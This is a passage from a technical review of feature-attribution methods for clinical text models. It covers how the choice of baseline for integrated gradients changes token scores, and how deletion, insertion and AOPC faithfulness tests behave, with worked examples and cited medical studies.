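| Risk for the baseline itself | 0.7% | 27% | 1.5% |

All three columns use the same model, note and output, but "fever" raises the risk in two of them and lowers it in the other. Ranked by absolute value, "intubated" is first with the zero vector as the baseline and third with the intensive care mean, behind "stable" and "the". The total also changes sign.

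Each column is correct for its own baseline. A patient with a 5.7% risk of death is a concern on a general ward but among the safer patients in intensive care. If a display colours "fever" red or green without naming the baseline, the reader has to guess which one was used.

In this simple model, changing the baseline moves all scores by the same amount, so their order from most positive to most negative stays the same. In a transformer, even that order can change, because a token's effect depends on its context and the baseline determines the context in which the method measures each gradient.

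Researchers have used or proposed at least seven kinds of baseline for medical models.

| Baseline | The scores explain why the output differs from the output for... |
|---|---|
| Zero vector | an input of zeros, which matches no word |
| Padding tokens | an empty record |
| Mask tokens | a text whose words are all hidden |
| Validation mean | an artificial average of the validation data |
| Sample of real notes | other patients, averaged over the sample |
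| Neutral prediction | a case the model considers typical or undecided |
| Generated healthy version | the same patient without the disease |

### Zeros, padding and masks

Zero vectors are popular baselines because they seem to contain no information. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* uses an all-zeros embedding for this reason. The assumption can fail badly for ordinary measurements. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A blood sugar of zero would be fatal, but with a zero baseline IG would give it a score of zero, because IG multiplies the gradients by the difference from the baseline. The same happens to any feature that equals its baseline value.

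In an embedding, zero has no such clinical meaning, but its position is arbitrary. A developer could add the same vector to every embedding in the table and have the next layer subtract it. Every text would get the same output as before, but the zero vector would lie at a different distance from "intubated", and the attribution scores would change. Niwarthana, Tan and Rajapakse (2026), in *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths*, a study of models that read genetic variants, note that attribution methods working in embedding space can give different scores to two networks that behave identically. Padding-token and mean-embedding baselines would shift with the rest of the table, so they avoid at least this version of the problem.

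Padding is the other common choice. Bakumenko and colleagues used it for notes, and *BiPETE* (2025) used it for a model that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from record codes. PyHealth, a software library for models of health records, also uses the padding token as its baseline. A clinician can at least understand a comparison with an empty record. However, models normally ignore padding, so they are not trained to give a sensible output for a record that contains only padding. That output need not be close to zero, and in the study by Zhou and colleagues it was 11.7%.

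A mask-token baseline hides words rather than removing them. BERT-type models are trained to predict masked words from the surrounding words. After "No hx of", a model can predict that the masked word is probably a disease, so masking "stroke" removes only part of that word's effect. When the whole note is masked, there are no surrounding words to predict from, which rarely occurs in training.

Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, compared four baselines on ordinary text: zeros, padding, masks and mean embeddings. Their model rates how strongly a text expresses agency, the capacity to set goals and reach them. They used 300 IG steps to explain its ratings of tweets, sentences from film reviews and women's accounts of verbal aggression. They measured comprehensiveness (how much the output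 changes without the top-ranked words) and sufficiency (how much it changes when only those words remain). The baselines performed very similarly, though masks were slightly but consistently the worst and the other three were practically equal.

Aghababaei and colleagues therefore prefer zeros mainly because the model's output for the zero baseline was usually closest to zero, so the scores almost added up to the rating itself. Zeros also gave smaller completeness errors than padding or the mean. The argument for an output near zero doesn't carry over to clinical risk. Zero is a natural neutral point on a scale from negative to positive agency, but in a mortality model a probability of zero means certain survival. The study also didn't test a validation mean. Its mean baseline averaged the language model's whole set of input embeddings, so a rare word presumably counted as much as "the".

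### The validation mean and the group-sparse schedule

The strongest case for a mean baseline comes from *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories* (Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson, 2026). Their inputs were sequences of codes from health records, not sentences. They wanted to give IG a principled baseline for sequences of discrete tokens, which it lacked, and to stop it from spreading its scores over so many codes that the result was hard to read.

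One study used the validation mean as its baseline, calling it "manifold-aware" because it keeps the points between baseline and input close to typical sequences. The mean raised comprehensiveness and lowered sufficiency, both improvements, in tests on predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and early mortality in the MDC dataset.

There is a simple geometric reason to expect the mean to stay near the data. For token embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_N$ with mean $\mu$, the average squared distance to a baseline vector $b$ is

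$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert e_j - b \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \lVert e_j - \mu \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu - b \rVert^2$$

Only the last term depends on $b$, and it is zero when $b = \mu$, so no other single vector is closer to the tokens on average. The zero vector is worse by $\lVert \mu \rVert^2$, which may be large or small depending on the model.

A baseline close to real tokens can still be unrealistic, because no patient has a record with the same average vector in every position. Niwarthana and colleagues object that the method moves the start of the path towards the data but keeps the path straight, so the points in between may still resemble no real input. In their own classifier for Parkinson's disease, they found that the gradients in such regions were large and variable. Their alternative moves from one patient's real genotype to another's in short steps, although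 each step still passes through points not observed in the data. An older method for text snaps every intermediate point to real tokens, but Niwarthana and colleagues point out that it does this for each token separately, so the combination may never occur.

Amirahmadi and colleagues addressed the problem of scattered scores by changing the steps along the line. Ordinary IG moves from baseline to input at an even pace. Their version, GS-IG, uses the schedule $\alpha(t) = t^\theta$, where $t$ runs evenly from 0 to 1. With $\theta$ above 1, more of the steps fall near the baseline. With $\theta$ below 1, more fall near the input. For each patient, the method chooses the $\theta$ that minimises

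$$\lVert \mathrm{IG} \rVert_{2,1} = \sum_i \sqrt{\sum_k \mathrm{IG}_{ik}^2}$$

This formula adds up the lengths of the tokens' score vectors. Minimising it tends to push all of a token's scores towards zero together, hence the name "group-sparse". GS-IG reduced this sum by 9 to 18%, with a negligible change in comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Niwarthana and colleagues raise a serious objection to this part. A different pace along the same line doesn't change the exact integral. If $g(\alpha)$ is the gradient at point $\alpha$, then

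$$\int_0^1 g(\alpha(t))\,\alpha'(t)\,dt = \int_0^1 g(\alpha)\,d\alpha$$

so any effect of the schedule must come from using a finite number of steps. The phrase "denies chest pain" from the previous section illustrates this. The exact score of "chest pain" is +0.375. With four steps, an even schedule gives +0.294 and $\theta = 2$ gives +0.268. With a thousand steps, both give +0.375.

If this objection is right, GS-IG selects, from several approximations of the same scores, the one with the smallest total length, which need not be the most accurate. Repeating the comparison with many more steps would test this by showing whether the 9 to 18% difference shrinks. The measure also falls if all scores shrink in equal proportion, which wouldn't make the explanation more concentrated. The case for the validation mean doesn't depend on either issue.

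### How a test can favour its own baseline

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency tests must replace the tokens they remove with something, and the choice of replacement can determine which baseline scores best. For the four-word note, one such test is to remove the two tokens with the largest absolute scores and measure the change in the logit.

| Removed tokens | Change with zeros in their place | Change with the intensive care mean in their place |
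|---|---|---|
| "intubated" and "fever", the top two against zeros | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| "stable" and "the", the top two against the intensive care mean | 0.3 | 2.3 |

Each baseline easily outperforms the others when the test also uses it as the replacement, because in an additive model a token's IG score is exactly the change that this replacement causes. The gains that Amirahmadi and colleagues report would be weak evidence if mean embeddings replaced the deleted codes, but much stronger evidence if the gains held for several replacements that do not resemble the mean.

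Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) provide a good model for testing baselines in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*. They explained predictions of death, readmission and long stays from intensive care records, and treated removed measurements in three ways: deleting them, replacing them with the training-set median, and replacing them with the patient's own value of the same variable at the nearest time. They report the third as their main result because it comes closest to a realistic patient. Niwarthana and colleagues similarly judge methods by two replacements with opposite biases.

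A word like "intubated" in a note has no nearest value, so researchers working on text have fewer baselines to choose from. Deleting the word avoids a replacement embedding, but it leaves an odd sentence and shifts every later token by one place. A language model could suggest a plausible substitute, but the result would then depend partly on that model.

### Real patients and neutral predictions

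Averaging embeddings produces one artificial patient. The alternative is to calculate the scores against each of many real patients and then average the scores. For IG, this is called expected gradients. The two kinds of averaging can give very different results.

This example uses the heart attack classifier again, with a validation set in which half the notes contain "denies chest pain" (output 0.15) and the other half contain neither term (output 0.10). The following scores are for a note with "denies chest pain".

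| Baseline | Output for the baseline | denies | chest pain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty text | 0.100 | −0.325 | +0.375 | +0.050 |
| Mean embedding | 0.288 | −0.244 | +0.106 | −0.138 |
| Average over the real notes | 0.125 | −0.163 | +0.188 | +0.025 |

The mean embedding combines half a denial with half a symptom, which does not represent a typical patient, and this model's output for it is almost twice as high as for any real note. The note therefore seems to lower the risk considerably when compared with that baseline, although it raises the risk slightly when compared with real patients.

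Hentschel (2026) describes the same problem in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*. For a nonlinear model, the output for the average input is generally not the average output. The paper is about the background sample in SHAP, the cases that supply values for hidden features. Users often take the full training data, a random sample or a few cluster centres, because these are convenient or seem representative. Hentschel argues that users should choose the sample to suit their question. If they want to explain why a prediction differs from the model's usual one, they should use real cases whose predictions are close to the average. The scores then add up to the difference they asked about.

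This principle is sensible, but Hentschel demonstrates it on an artificial regression problem and handwritten digits, and it would be harder to apply to clinical notes. SHAP combines the visible features of one case with the hidden features of another, and Hentschel acknowledges that the mixtures may be unrealistic. Mixing two notes jumbles their words, so "denies" from one patient may land in front of "fever" from another. Expected gradients has a related problem because token 40 in one note doesn't correspond to token 40 in the next.

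Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, define neutrality differently. They place the baseline on the decision boundary, where the model is undecided between the classes, and search for a suitable boundary point for each input. They want the sign of a score to show which way a feature pushes the prediction, for example whether the volume of the hippocampus pushes it toward "healthy" or "Alzheimer's disease". So far they have tested the method on synthetic data.

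For rare outcomes, the two possible neutral points, the average risk and the 50% boundary, are far apart. Of the MIMIC-IV stays that Yeo and colleagues used, 14.4% ended in death. For a patient with a predicted risk of 30%, the scores would add up to +0.94 on the logit scale against the average risk and −0.85 against the boundary. A hospital that sends an alert at 10% might prefer that threshold as its reference, and Hentschel's method allows this.

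Word scores can differ even when the reference output is agreed, because two baselines with different words can have the same output. In the additive model, a baseline of four ward means contributes 0.8 in total, and so does a baseline with one word that contributes 0.8 and three that contribute nothing. The note's total is +1.4 with either baseline, but if the 0.8 word is in the position of "intubated", the score of "intubated" falls from +1.4 to +0.8.

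### The same patient without the disease

Several of these methods try to keep the baseline close to real data. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) shows, using images, that this can still fail in medicine. In pressure recordings of the oesophagus, the sign of disease can be that normal contractions are missing. A baseline of zeros has no contractions either, so the input and baseline don't differ where the disease is. Samples from the training data don't reliably solve the problem, because they show other people's anatomy and the path from one person's image to another's passes through implausible images.

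Geiger and colleagues therefore set three conditions for a baseline. It should give the model no evidence of the disease, be clinically plausible, and be close to the actual input. A healthy version of the same patient meets all three. They produced these baselines for IG with two image generators. They then measured how well the attribution scores matched the diseased regions marked in the datasets, where 1 would be a perfect match.

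| Baseline | Oesophagus recordings | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Mean of normal cases | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 50 random training images | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Healthy version, diffusion model | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Healthy version, autoencoder | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

On brain scans, a baseline averaged from normal cases did less than half as well as a baseline of zeros. A mean may therefore not always be the safer choice, but this doesn't refute Amirahmadi and colleagues, because averaging many brain scans produces a blur and averaging record codes may behave differently. Results for images also vary. Morasso and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which mean images did better than zeros.

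One study also measured overlap with a marked region, which shows plausibility, while the other measured comprehensiveness, which is meant to show faithfulness. Geiger and colleagues decided not to rely on deletion tests after trying them on a map they had constructed with no scores outside the diseased region. The map should have done very well, but it did not on any of the three datasets. Either the classifiers used information from outside the region or the replaced pixels disrupted their predictions, and the experiment did not show which. If the classifiers did use outside information, confining a map to the region makes it less faithful.

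When the baseline is a healthy version of the note, only the words that differ between the two versions can get a nonzero score. Suppose a generator rewrites the four-word note, replacing "intubated" with "awake", which contributes −0.2 to the logit, and "fever" with "afebrile", which contributes −0.3. The scores are then +1.8 for "intubated", +1.2 for "fever" and exactly zero for "the" and "stable", which did not change. This explanation omits that "stable" lowers the logit by 0.4. A template heading used mainly for very sick patients would also get zero if the generator left it in place, even if the model relied on it. That may be acceptable to a doctor asking about the disease, but a developer looking for shortcuts, which are cues that predict the outcome only in the training data, would miss one.

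A healthy patient's note is harder to use as a baseline than a healthy patient's image. The image has the same number of pixels as the original, but the note is usually shorter than the original and has different sentences. IG needs a baseline embedding for each token in the original note, so someone has to decide which words in the two notes correspond.

### What a mean inherits from the validation set

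A validation-mean baseline compares every patient's notes with those of the patients in the validation set. Suppose developers build the mean from intensive care and ward notes, with a share $s$ of the tokens coming from intensive care. In the additive model, the mean contributes $0.2 + 0.8s$. "Fever" contributes 0.9, so its score is positive if $s$ is below 87.5% and negative if it is above.

The share of tokens can differ greatly from the share of patients. If the two groups have the same number of patients but each intensive care patient has ten times as many tokens, $s$ is 91% and "fever" scores −0.03. If the developers instead average within each patient and then across patients, $s$ is 50% and the score is +0.30. The phrase "the mean input embedding" could describe either calculation.

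Prevalence has a similar effect. Developers sometimes balance their data so that half of the patients have the outcome. In a mortality model, this gives more weight to words in the notes of dying patients. The mean then contributes more, and every token in every note gets a lower score.

A mean baseline also depends on how notes are written. Headings, copied passages and the underscores that replace names in MIMIC all shift the mean, so a new note template can change the scores even if the model and the patients stay the same. A second hospital that adopts the model must either keep the original mean, which compares its patients with those in Boston, or calculate its own, which makes the two hospitals' scores hard to compare. If it recalculates the mean and the score for "intubated" drops from +1.4 to +0.6, the model may still be treating the word exactly as before.

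### What a paper should report

"We used integrated gradients" is not enough for a reader to interpret a highlighted note, or for another team to reproduce it. A paper should also give:

- The question and the baseline chosen to answer it, including the treatment of special tokens. Aghababaei and colleagues, for example, keep the start, end and padding markers the same in the baseline as in the text, so these get a score of zero.
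- For a mean or a sample, the hospital, unit, period and share of patients with the outcome, whether long notes count for more, and whether the average includes padding. For a sample, Hentschel recommends reporting the number of reference cases and their average prediction.
- The model's output for the baseline, on the same scale as the scores. In the four-word example, 27% against 0.7% would alert a reader at once that the columns answer different questions.
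- The number of steps and the remaining completeness error, especially if the method adjusts the schedule.
- What replaced deleted tokens in any test of the scores, with results for at least one replacement that doesn't resemble the baseline.
- The same notes explained with a second reasonable baseline, and how many of the top-ranked tokens changed sign or dropped out of the list.

Researchers who use a mean vector as the baseline can also publish that vector. It is only a few hundred numbers long, and it normally reveals very little about any one patient if the validation set is large.

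## Do the highlighted tokens drive the prediction?

Developers can test the scores from any baseline on the model itself. If "intubated" drives a predicted 70% risk of death, deleting the word from the note should lower the predicted risk. Most tests of faithfulness build on this idea. They need no medical expert because they compare the highlights with the model's outputs, not a doctor's opinion. But a note without its key words is a strange text, so the model's output for it may reveal little about how the model handles real notes.

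### Hiding and restoring words

Two common measures come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the top-ranked tokens. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $m(r)$ is the output for those tokens alone. Good highlights have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. If comprehensiveness is negative, the model became more confident after losing its supposed evidence.

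Both results depend on how many tokens count as top-ranked. The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) avoids a single cut-off by hiding the ranked tokens one after another and averaging the change in output:

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl[m(x) - m(x \setminus r_{1:k})\bigr]$$

Here $r_{1:k}$ stands for the $k$ highest-ranked tokens. Because documents differ in length, *ERASER* hides the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens rather than a fixed number.

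Deletion and insertion tests come from *RISE* (2018), a paper on image classifiers. Deletion uses the same curve as AOPC but measures the area under it, so a smaller area is better. Insertion starts from an empty input and restores the top-ranked parts first. For text, the gain after $k$ tokens is $m(r_{1:k}) - m(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty text.

The invented intensive-care note shows how the curves work, under the assumption that each word adds a fixed score to the logit regardless of the other words. The three top-ranked words are "intubated" (+1.60), "unresponsive" (+1.40) and "stroke" (+0.60). For comparison, the last column shows the effect of hiding "Lungs", "Pt" and "hx of", which have scores close to zero.

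| Terms hidden or restored | Risk after hiding top-ranked words | Risk after restoring them to an empty note | Risk after hiding low-scoring terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| 1 | 32% | 35% | 71% |
| 2 | 10% | 69% | 70% |
| 3 | 6% | 80% | 69% |

Over three steps, the AOPC is 0.54 for the top-ranked words and 0.00 for the low-scoring words. The top two words alone produce almost the full prediction, so their sufficiency is 0.01. Adding "stroke" changes the sufficiency to −0.10, because the shortened note lacks "No" and "clear", which lower the predicted risk.

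The method scores higher on the test for ranking "stroke" third, although this patient never had a stroke. The higher score is correct because the word does affect the model's prediction.

A positive AOPC means little without a baseline, so *ERASER* also reports results for random scores. On film reviews, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores. On full-text reports of clinical trials, classified by an older type of network, LIME reached 0.006, compared with −0.001 for random scores. The best method on these reports, simple gradients, reached only 0.046.

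Researchers still rely on these measures. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) justifies using them by a comparison with four other measures, in which they ranked more faithful explanations higher and took little compute. Zhou and colleagues used AOPC to compare SHAP with integrated gradients on medical text.

AOPC depends only on how the scores rank the tokens, so it cannot reveal scores that are too large or too small. Infidelity, one of four measures in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), depends on their size. It is the average squared difference between the actual change in output and the change that the scores predict when the input is changed at random. In the phrase "denies chest pain", removing "denies" raises the output by twice the size of its Shapley value, so the squared error for this change is about 0.11.

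### Why deletion and insertion can disagree

The same phrase shows that even exact Shapley values can do well on one test and badly on the other. Hiding "chest pain" in the full phrase lowers the output by only 0.05, while adding it to an empty text raises the output by 0.70. Its Shapley value is the average of these two changes, but each test measures only one of them.

Repetition also weakens the deletion test. If a note contains "intubated" twice, hiding one copy may barely change the probability. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) gives an example with two cues that support the same prediction. Removing one cue lowers the logit from 4.5 to 2.8, a considerable loss of evidence, but lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. Measuring the change in logits makes such losses visible, but when Delaunay computed SHAP scores using both logits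 and probabilities, logits did not consistently improve the explanations on natural text.

Image researchers have noticed that the choice of test can favour particular methods. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion because it starts from the real image and at first stays close to it, while insertion starts from a black image. It also reports that focused maps tend to do better at deletion and spread-out maps at insertion. Researchers who report only one of the two results may therefore have picked the test that suits their method.

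### A dementia detector whose highlights fail

The clearest recent example from medicine is *Behind the [MASK]* (Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, 2026), a study of models that detect dementia from speech transcripts. The training data were 105 conversations, mostly about health, and 108 descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture, a kitchen scene in which a boy reaches for a cookie jar. The test data were 48 more descriptions of the picture, half of them by people with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia.

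They compared three versions of BERT and trained each with five random seeds:

- An ordinary classifier reads the transcript and makes its prediction from the start marker.
- A prompt-based model reads the transcript inside a template that ends with "Patient has diagnosis" and a mask token. It predicts the masked word, and words such as "dementia" and "disordered" count towards dementia.
- A control model reads the same template but makes its prediction from the start marker.

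The prompt-based model had the highest accuracy, at 0.83 against 0.81 for the other two. The difference is one transcript out of 48, and the ordinary classifier ranked patients by risk slightly better (an AUC of 0.89 against 0.88).

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the diagnosis from the list of numbers that a model holds for a single token in its final layer. The probe worked best at the prompt-based model's mask position, with an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.76 at the same model's start marker and 0.77 at the ordinary classifier's start marker. When they shuffled the diagnoses, the F1 at the mask position fell to 0.47, so the probe had not simply memorised arbitrary labels.

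The highlights were much less convincing. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde used integrated gradients to score each token's contribution to the probability of dementia, then averaged the scores for each token that occurred often enough. "Reach" had the highest average (+0.25), followed by "out" and "something", and "cookies" was fifth (+0.11). "Okay" had by far the lowest (−0.52), followed by "lid" and "guess". Most of these words describe the picture or are common in ordinary conversation. Even "uh" had a slightly negative average, although hesitations can be associated with cognitive impairment.

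Some of these averages are also unreliable. "Reach" occurs only 11 times in the test transcripts, and for "cookies" the standard deviation across the five seeds (0.19) is larger than the average.

The next table gives the deletion and insertion test results for the tokens with the highest positive scores. If these tokens support a diagnosis of dementia, hiding them should lower the probability and restoring them should raise it, so all the numbers should be positive.

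| Model | Test | Top 5% | Top 20% | Top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-based | Deletion | +0.008 | +0.006 | −0.032 |
| Prompt-based | Insertion | −0.019 | −0.035 | −0.092 |
| Ordinary classifier | Deletion | +0.026 | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| Ordinary classifier | Insertion | +0.037 | +0.081 | +0.122 |
| Control with template | Deletion | +0.030 | +0.043 | +0.026 |
| Control with template | Insertion | +0.028 | +0.079 | +0.123 |

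Restoring the words highlighted as evidence for dementia made the most accurate model less likely to predict dementia. The template cannot be the only reason, because the control model receives the same words and its insertion scores rise. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde suspect that the cause is the prediction at the mask position. That prediction combines the transcript with the template's wording and the list of diagnosis words, so it may not separate neatly into contributions from single words.

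The probe results and the highlights are compatible. By the final layer, the activations at the mask position can reflect the whole transcript, so a probe can recover the diagnosis from them even if no small set of words indicates it.

However, the negative insertion scores are weaker evidence than they look, because at 5% and 20% they are within one standard deviation of zero across the seeds. The effect is clearest at 50%, which the researchers treat as a stress test because so much of the transcript is missing. The deletion results are also weak for the ordinary classifier, so its highlights pass the insertion test much more convincingly than the deletion test.

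The description of the insertion test is also incomplete. As the paper defines it, the test starts from a transcript with only the selected tokens masked. Restoring them would recreate the original transcript, so insertion and deletion would always give the same number. The numbers differ, so the starting transcript must have had more tokens masked, perhaps all of them.

A fully masked transcript may already get a high probability of dementia. When the researchers ranked tokens by absolute score and restored the top half, the prompt-based model's average probability fell by 0.35, so it must have started at 0.35 or higher. Restoring almost any words might then lower the probability, even well-chosen ones. Restoring the same number of random tokens would show whether the top-ranked ones do worse than chance, but the study has no such control.

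The researchers also applied Partition SHAP to one of the five prompt-based models. It highlighted the same kinds of words as integrated gradients, but often with different signs. Of the 20 tokens with the most extreme average scores under integrated gradients, only 11 had the same sign under SHAP, and about 10 would match by chance. The rank correlation between the two methods was 0.362. "Cookies" counted towards dementia under one method and against it under the other. This comparison does not show which method is right, because the researchers did not run deletion or insertion tests on the SHAP scores.

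### LIME on discharge summaries

Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) did include random deletion in their study of written notes, *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*. They took 467 MIMIC-IV discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones, trained a transformer to predict whether a patient had stayed in hospital longer than the median, and explained its predictions with LIME.

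In 20 summaries, the ten tokens that LIME ranked highest were removed one at a time. The model's confidence typically dropped sharply after the first one or two removals and hardly changed after the third or fourth. Removing random tokens lowered confidence less and more gradually. LIME had therefore found a few words that mattered, but a clinician who reads all ten will probably give too much weight to the rest.

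Miok and colleagues also counted which tokens LIME ranked highest. Among the most frequent were "no", "and", "Your", numbers and the underscores that replace names in MIMIC. Terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy" (an examination of the bladder) became prominent only after the researchers filtered out function words and symbols. They regard this as a weakness of token-level explanations, but the original ranking could equally be an accurate account of what the model uses. "No" can reverse the meaning of a finding, and underscores may be more common in some kinds of summary. Filtering out such tokens makes the list more plausible but could make it less faithful to the model. A deletion test on just these tokens would help to show whether the model relies on them.

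The last experiment used an invented note about a 65-year-old woman with diabetes, chest pain and signs of heart damage. LIME produced 500 versions of the note with random words missing. For 86 of them (17%), including some with only ten tokens, the model put the probability of a long stay above 0.75. One version, with a probability of 0.778, contained the fragments "chronic disease", "presented with pain" and "for nitroglycerin".

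It is less clear that these scores are wrong. The fragments still describe a sick patient, and the paper doesn't give the intact note's score to compare with 0.778. The model was also trained only on patients with kidney stones, so a note about chest pain was already unusual for it.

Miok and colleagues extend their conclusions to SHAP, but they tested only LIME. SHAP also hides random sets of words, so it probably produces similar fragments. They also list instability between runs as a problem, but they did not run LIME twice on the same note in any of the three experiments.

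### Text unlike any the model has seen

As the broken notes illustrate, the main objection to all these tests is that a model learns from complete texts, so its training doesn't determine what it should do with a note that is half missing.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, illustrate the problem with a simple case. Suppose developers train BERT to rate single words as positive or negative. Hiding the word leaves only a mask token, which never appeared in this training. The model's output for the mask token therefore depends largely on accidents such as random initialization, and so does any score measured against that output.

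Hase and colleagues object that readers take a highlight to show what the model learned from its data, when it may partly show how the model happens to react to input it never learned to handle. Earlier critics had argued that when hiding a word lowers the output, nobody can tell whether the cause is the missing information or the strange-looking text. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak because, for a particular trained model, hiding the word certainly caused the change.

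They also compared how much accuracy BERT and a related model lost under different ways of hiding tokens, using two sets of short texts with 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens hidden at random. Accuracy fell least when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or stopped the model from attending to them. Using zero vectors was up to 10 points worse than using mask tokens. Averaging over plausible substitutes from a language model was often more than 10 points worse than the best option, although the substituted texts looked the most natural.

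This ranking may not hold for other types of model. Models that generate text one token at a time usually have no mask token, so Delaunay deletes words by default. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* recommends comparing results only if the tests hide tokens in the same way.

A method can also score well simply because it resembles the test. Hase and colleagues tried random sets of tokens and kept whichever set scored best. With the same computing budget, this search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. A set found this way triggers the prediction on its own, but the model may not have relied on those tokens when given the whole text.

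### Retraining, masked training and milder tests

One reply to the objection is to hide the tokens and retrain the model, so that its training data also contains masked texts. If the tokens were important, the new model should perform worse than one trained on texts with random tokens hidden. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, refined this approach by recalculating the scores after each round of hiding and retraining. A second mention of the same fact can then move to the top of the ranking once the first is hidden.

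"Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP by Recursively Masking Allegedly Important Tokens ..." measures how much a model's performance falls when the tokens scored as most important are masked and the model is retrained. Its eight datasets include MIMIC-III notes labelled for diabetes and anaemia. Recalculating the scores after each round of masking matters when notes contain copied text, because a masked passage may still appear elsewhere in the note. On the diabetes notes, simple gradients appeared faithful only when the scores were recalculated. For the transformer tested, simple gradients also did better than integrated gradients on both sets of notes, but the margins of error were wide.

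Retraining has two serious drawbacks. Every round creates a new model, so it evaluates a type of model rather than the particular one a hospital uses. It can also leak the answer. If the masks always cover "bad" in negative film reviews, a review that still shows "bad" must be positive, and the retrained model can learn this. Madsen and colleagues note that such leaks can make a method look less faithful than it is, but not more.

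Developers can instead train the model on texts with hidden tokens. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with most of its tokens hidden at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by only 0.7 points on average over six datasets, and accuracy on texts with hidden tokens rose by up to 22.9 points. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) uses a similar training procedure and adds a statistical test of whether masked texts still fall outside the model's training distribution.

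The explanations then scored lower. LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 48 to 34 percentage points on reports of clinical trials, and from 52 to 36 on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. Some of the earlier success apparently came from the models' fragility rather than from well-chosen words. This seems the most practical remedy for a new clinical classifier, because developers deploy the same model they test. It helps with a classifier already in use only if the developers replace that classifier.

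Milder tests are meant to avoid the problem without new training. They keep or remove each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score, instead of removing all the top-ranked tokens. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in the usual version. Suppose one method gives two tokens scores of 0.8 and 0.4, and another gives them 0.64 and 0.16. Both rank the tokens in the same order, but when the scores are used as the chances of keeping a token, the first method keeps 1.2 tokens on average and the second keeps 0.8. The first method may do better on the test just because the model sees more text.

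Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same number of tokens on average. Squaring the first pair of scores gives exactly the second, so the apparent difference disappears. After this correction, no method was clearly best on the sufficiency test in their experiments with Llama and Mistral. However, the test still replaces removed tokens with zero vectors, which were among the more disruptive replacements Hase and colleagues tested.

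Random deletion is the simplest control. Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues (2024), in *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support*, masked tokens in intensive care notes and measured how well a model still predicted death. Masking the 15 tokens with the highest attention-based scores lowered the AUC from 0.80 to 0.73. The AUC stayed at 0.80 when they masked 15 random tokens, so masking that many tokens did not by itself reduce performance.

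Hiding random tokens is an imperfect control, because most of them are words like "the" or "of". Hiding "intubated" removes medical information, but it may also leave a stranger sentence than hiding "the" does. A stricter control would hide words of the same kind and frequency as the highlighted ones.

*TextFocus* (2024) tests attribution methods without hiding any of the text. It joins sentences from different classes into one text and checks whether a method's scores for a class fall on the sentences that belong to it. Integrated gradients did best overall among six methods on three sentence classification tasks. The test would be hard to adapt to mortality prediction because the label belongs to the patient, not to single sentences. Most sentences in the notes of a patient who died, such as "Lungs clear", could appear in anyone's record.

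### Why raw scores do not compare models

Even with natural inputs and good controls, AOPC can't show which of two models has the more faithful explanations. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with two simple models that add up the contributions of four features. Each feature's true contribution is known, so the explanations are perfect by construction.

| Model | Contributions, largest first | Total drop after each step | AOPC |
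|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0.0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second model gets a higher score only because it relies on fewer features. The score also depends on how features combine. If either of two features is enough for the full effect, hiding just one doesn't change the prediction, so even the best possible ranking gets a low AOPC. Copied text in medical records may have this effect. If the same diagnosis appears in five joined notes, AOPC could be low even if the explanation is perfect.

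Edin and colleagues therefore calculate the lowest and highest AOPC that any ranking of the tokens could achieve for the given model and text, and rescale the result:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

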